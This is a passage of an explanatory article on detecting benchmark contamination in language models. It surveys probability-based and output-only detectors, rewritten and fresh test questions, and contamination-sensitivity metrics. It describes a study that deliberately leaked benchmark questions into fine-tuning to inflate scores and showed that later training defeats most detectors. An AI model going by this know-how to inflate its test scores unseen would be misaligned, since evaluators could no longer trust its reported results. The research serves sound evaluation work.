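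The three older probability methods did much worse in the second study, although the two studies used many of the same models, so the methods' accuracy evidently depends on the choice of texts. In both studies, most of the seen texts came from pretraining corpora, such as Wikipedia articles and program code, while the unseen texts were benchmarks and newer documents. Some of the difference in scores between seen and unseen texts could therefore reflect the kind of text rather than whether the model had trained on it. Fine-tuning experiments provide better evidence for CoDeC, because training a model on a dataset raised its score for that dataset above 90%.

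However, a high CoDeC score doesn't show that a model trained on the test questions themselves. After Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned a model on part of MMLU, other MMLU questions also got high scores, while scores for related question-answering benchmarks rose only slightly. CoDeC therefore detects familiarity with a dataset's style and structure, which a model also gains by training on the training portion of a legitimate random split.

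Scores below the highest range are also ambiguous. Most unseen datasets scored below 20%, but some reached 60%, either because they resembled the training data or because their texts were so varied that an added example acted as noise. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning sign and recommend comparing several models on the same dataset. This rule fails for GPT-OSS 20B, an open OpenAI model, which scored above 99% on every dataset. It tends to end the text and start a chat or a reasoning process, so any added context lowers its confidence. Labels such as "Question:" can cause the opposite error, because they lower the score if they weren't in the training text.

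### Detection from outputs alone

Many commercial services don't reveal token probabilities, so for these Lau and colleagues give the model the text up to a certain token and check whether it predicts the next one correctly. They do this once with the text alone and once with excerpts from three similar documents in front of it. The excerpts more often correct a wrong prediction when the text is unseen, and more often spoil a right one when the text comes from the training data.

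Only about 10% of positions change, so checking positions at random wastes most of the queries. Lau and colleagues instead choose 16 positions per text from the tokens that appear in the same order in both the text and the added excerpts. For 100 texts, this takes at most 3,200 queries. The method is good at classifying whole datasets but much weaker on single documents, where the AUC was about 74%, so an evaluator who used it to sort test questions one by one would make many mistakes.

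The signal from pretraining mostly remained after later fine-tuning. The AUC matched or exceeded the base model's in six of eight fine-tuned versions of open models. In the other two, both versions of OLMo 7B, it fell from 91.0% to 85.9%.

The method worked far less well on current commercial models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 usually replied as an assistant instead of continuing the text, and gave the expected token at only about 1% of positions. For Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, datasets they had probably trained on scored close to texts from 2026. Lau and colleagues suggest that a very capable model predicts both familiar and unfamiliar text so well that few predictions are left to change. They also caution that output alone can't prove that a developer used specific data.

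### Fresh and rewritten questions

An evaluator can compare a model's score on a published test with its score on questions it can't have seen. If the two sets are equally difficult, the difference directly measures how much contamination raised the published score. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes tests that use competition problems released after a model's training data ended. A new mathematics problem can require the same skill as an old one, but a factual question about a new event requires a fact the model has had no chance to learn, so a low score on such questions doesn't show that its old score was inflated.

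For factual knowledge, a better comparison uses new questions about facts that are as obscure as those in the original test and from the same period. If the model scores 80% on the published questions and 50% on the new ones, its training data probably overlapped with the published ones. An older model that can't have trained on the published test can serve as a check. If it also scores 30 points lower on the new questions, they are simply harder.

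Rewriting the published questions keeps their difficulty more constant. One such method, PaCoST, pairs each benchmark question with a similar one and tests whether the model is significantly more confident on the originals, according to *LastingBench* (2025). A large gap suggests that the model has memorised the wording.

The absence of a gap between scores on the original and rewritten questions is harder to interpret. A model that learned the fact from a leaked copy of the question may answer both versions equally well, as Llama 3 did in the experiments of Chai and colleagues. Changing the names, numbers or answer in a mathematics problem can stop a model from relying on this kind of memory, but changing the answer to a factual question means asking about a different fact.

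New questions also don't stay unseen. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out that a model with access to outside sources could acquire a benchmark the same day it was created. It recommends secret test sets, encrypted test files and marker strings that make copies easy to find. It also stresses that detection can reveal contamination but never rule it out.

### Six benchmarks in a fine-tuning set

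In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much deliberately leaking benchmark questions into training can raise scores, and whether detection methods could identify the leak. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 13,735 examples, made up of 10,000 ordinary reasoning examples and three copies of every question in six mathematics and science benchmarks. A stronger model wrote the solutions.

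| Fine-tuning data | Average score on the six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| 15,000 ordinary examples | 42.5 |
| 10,000 ordinary examples and the six benchmarks | 53.3 |
| 1.2 million ordinary examples | 61.2 |

The leak raised the average by 10.8 points over the model trained on 15,000 ordinary examples. Its effect was probably larger, because that model had 5,000 more ordinary examples than the contaminated one. In a separate comparison, training on 10,000 ordinary examples without the benchmarks gave an average of only 38.4. On Minerva Math, a set of quantitative problems, the contaminated model scored 44.5, compared with 37.5 for the model trained on 1.2 million examples.

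The contaminated model still failed nearly half the questions on average, although its training data included a solution to every one. Some solutions were wrong because the stronger model had not solved every problem. Long solutions are also much harder to memorise than a name or a date, so a similar leak of short factual questions would probably bring the score closer to 100%.

Wang and colleagues leaked half of each benchmark into training and tested whether ten detectors could tell the leaked questions from the others. Several did so moderately well at first. Further training made these detectors less effective, though the models kept most of their gain in benchmark score. When the leak came at the end of training, in models that were already good at reasoning, most detectors did little better than chance. The models' confidence had risen about as much on the unseen half as on the leaked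 half. A detector that relies on greater confidence on memorised questions can't separate the halves if training on one raises confidence on both.

This is consistent with Lau and colleagues' finding that signals mostly survive fine-tuning. They looked for whole pretraining datasets and compared them with different texts, whereas Wang and colleagues tried to separate two halves of the same benchmark. The second task, on which the detectors are least reliable, is much closer to determining whether a gain on unseen items comes from overlap.

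### Reporting how far a score depends on contamination

Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, propose publishing a measure of each score's credibility along with the score. They define contamination sensitivity as the rate at which accuracy rises when the model receives hints connected with contaminated data:

$$CS = \left.\frac{\partial m(\lambda)}{\partial \lambda}\right|_{\lambda=0}$$

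$\lambda$ is the strength of the hints and $m(\lambda)$ is the expected accuracy. A high $\lambda$ means the score may depend heavily on contamination. Nobody can measure $\lambda$ directly, so Song and colleagues use an indirect test. In the baseline, one copy of a model passes on each question as completely as it can, and a second copy answers from that message alone. In the other condition, between one and nine copies each delete part of the question, reword it and add irrelevant material, and the answering copy sees only their combined messages.

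Damaged questions should be harder, so Song and colleagues interpret a score above the baseline as a sign that the fragments triggered recall of the test. They tested 12 models on 100 multiple-choice questions. Five models exceeded their baseline with one damaged version, and 10 did with eight. Qwen3.5-35B's score rose by as much as 26 points, while DeepSeek-Chat exceeded its baseline in only one of nine settings.

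The evidence that this measures contamination is weak. Song and colleagues counted any rise as a violation, but if the damage made no difference, about half the models would exceed their baseline by chance. In a typical comparison, about 25 of the 100 answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse, which gives a margin of error of about 10 points for a single model. The larger rises need an explanation other than chance, but it may not be contamination. Nine damaged versions can together contain more of the question than one imperfect copy, and having several versions may make it easier for a model to answer. Repeating the test with newly written questions would help, because a similar rise there could not come from a leaked test.

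Evaluators with access to the training data can show more directly how much a score depends on contamination by publishing separate scores for questions with and without equivalents in that data, and the results of control runs. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends that evaluators without that access record the kind of contamination they looked for, the access they had, the data they used to calibrate the detector, its false alarm rate, and the time between the benchmark's release and the model's training data cutoff.
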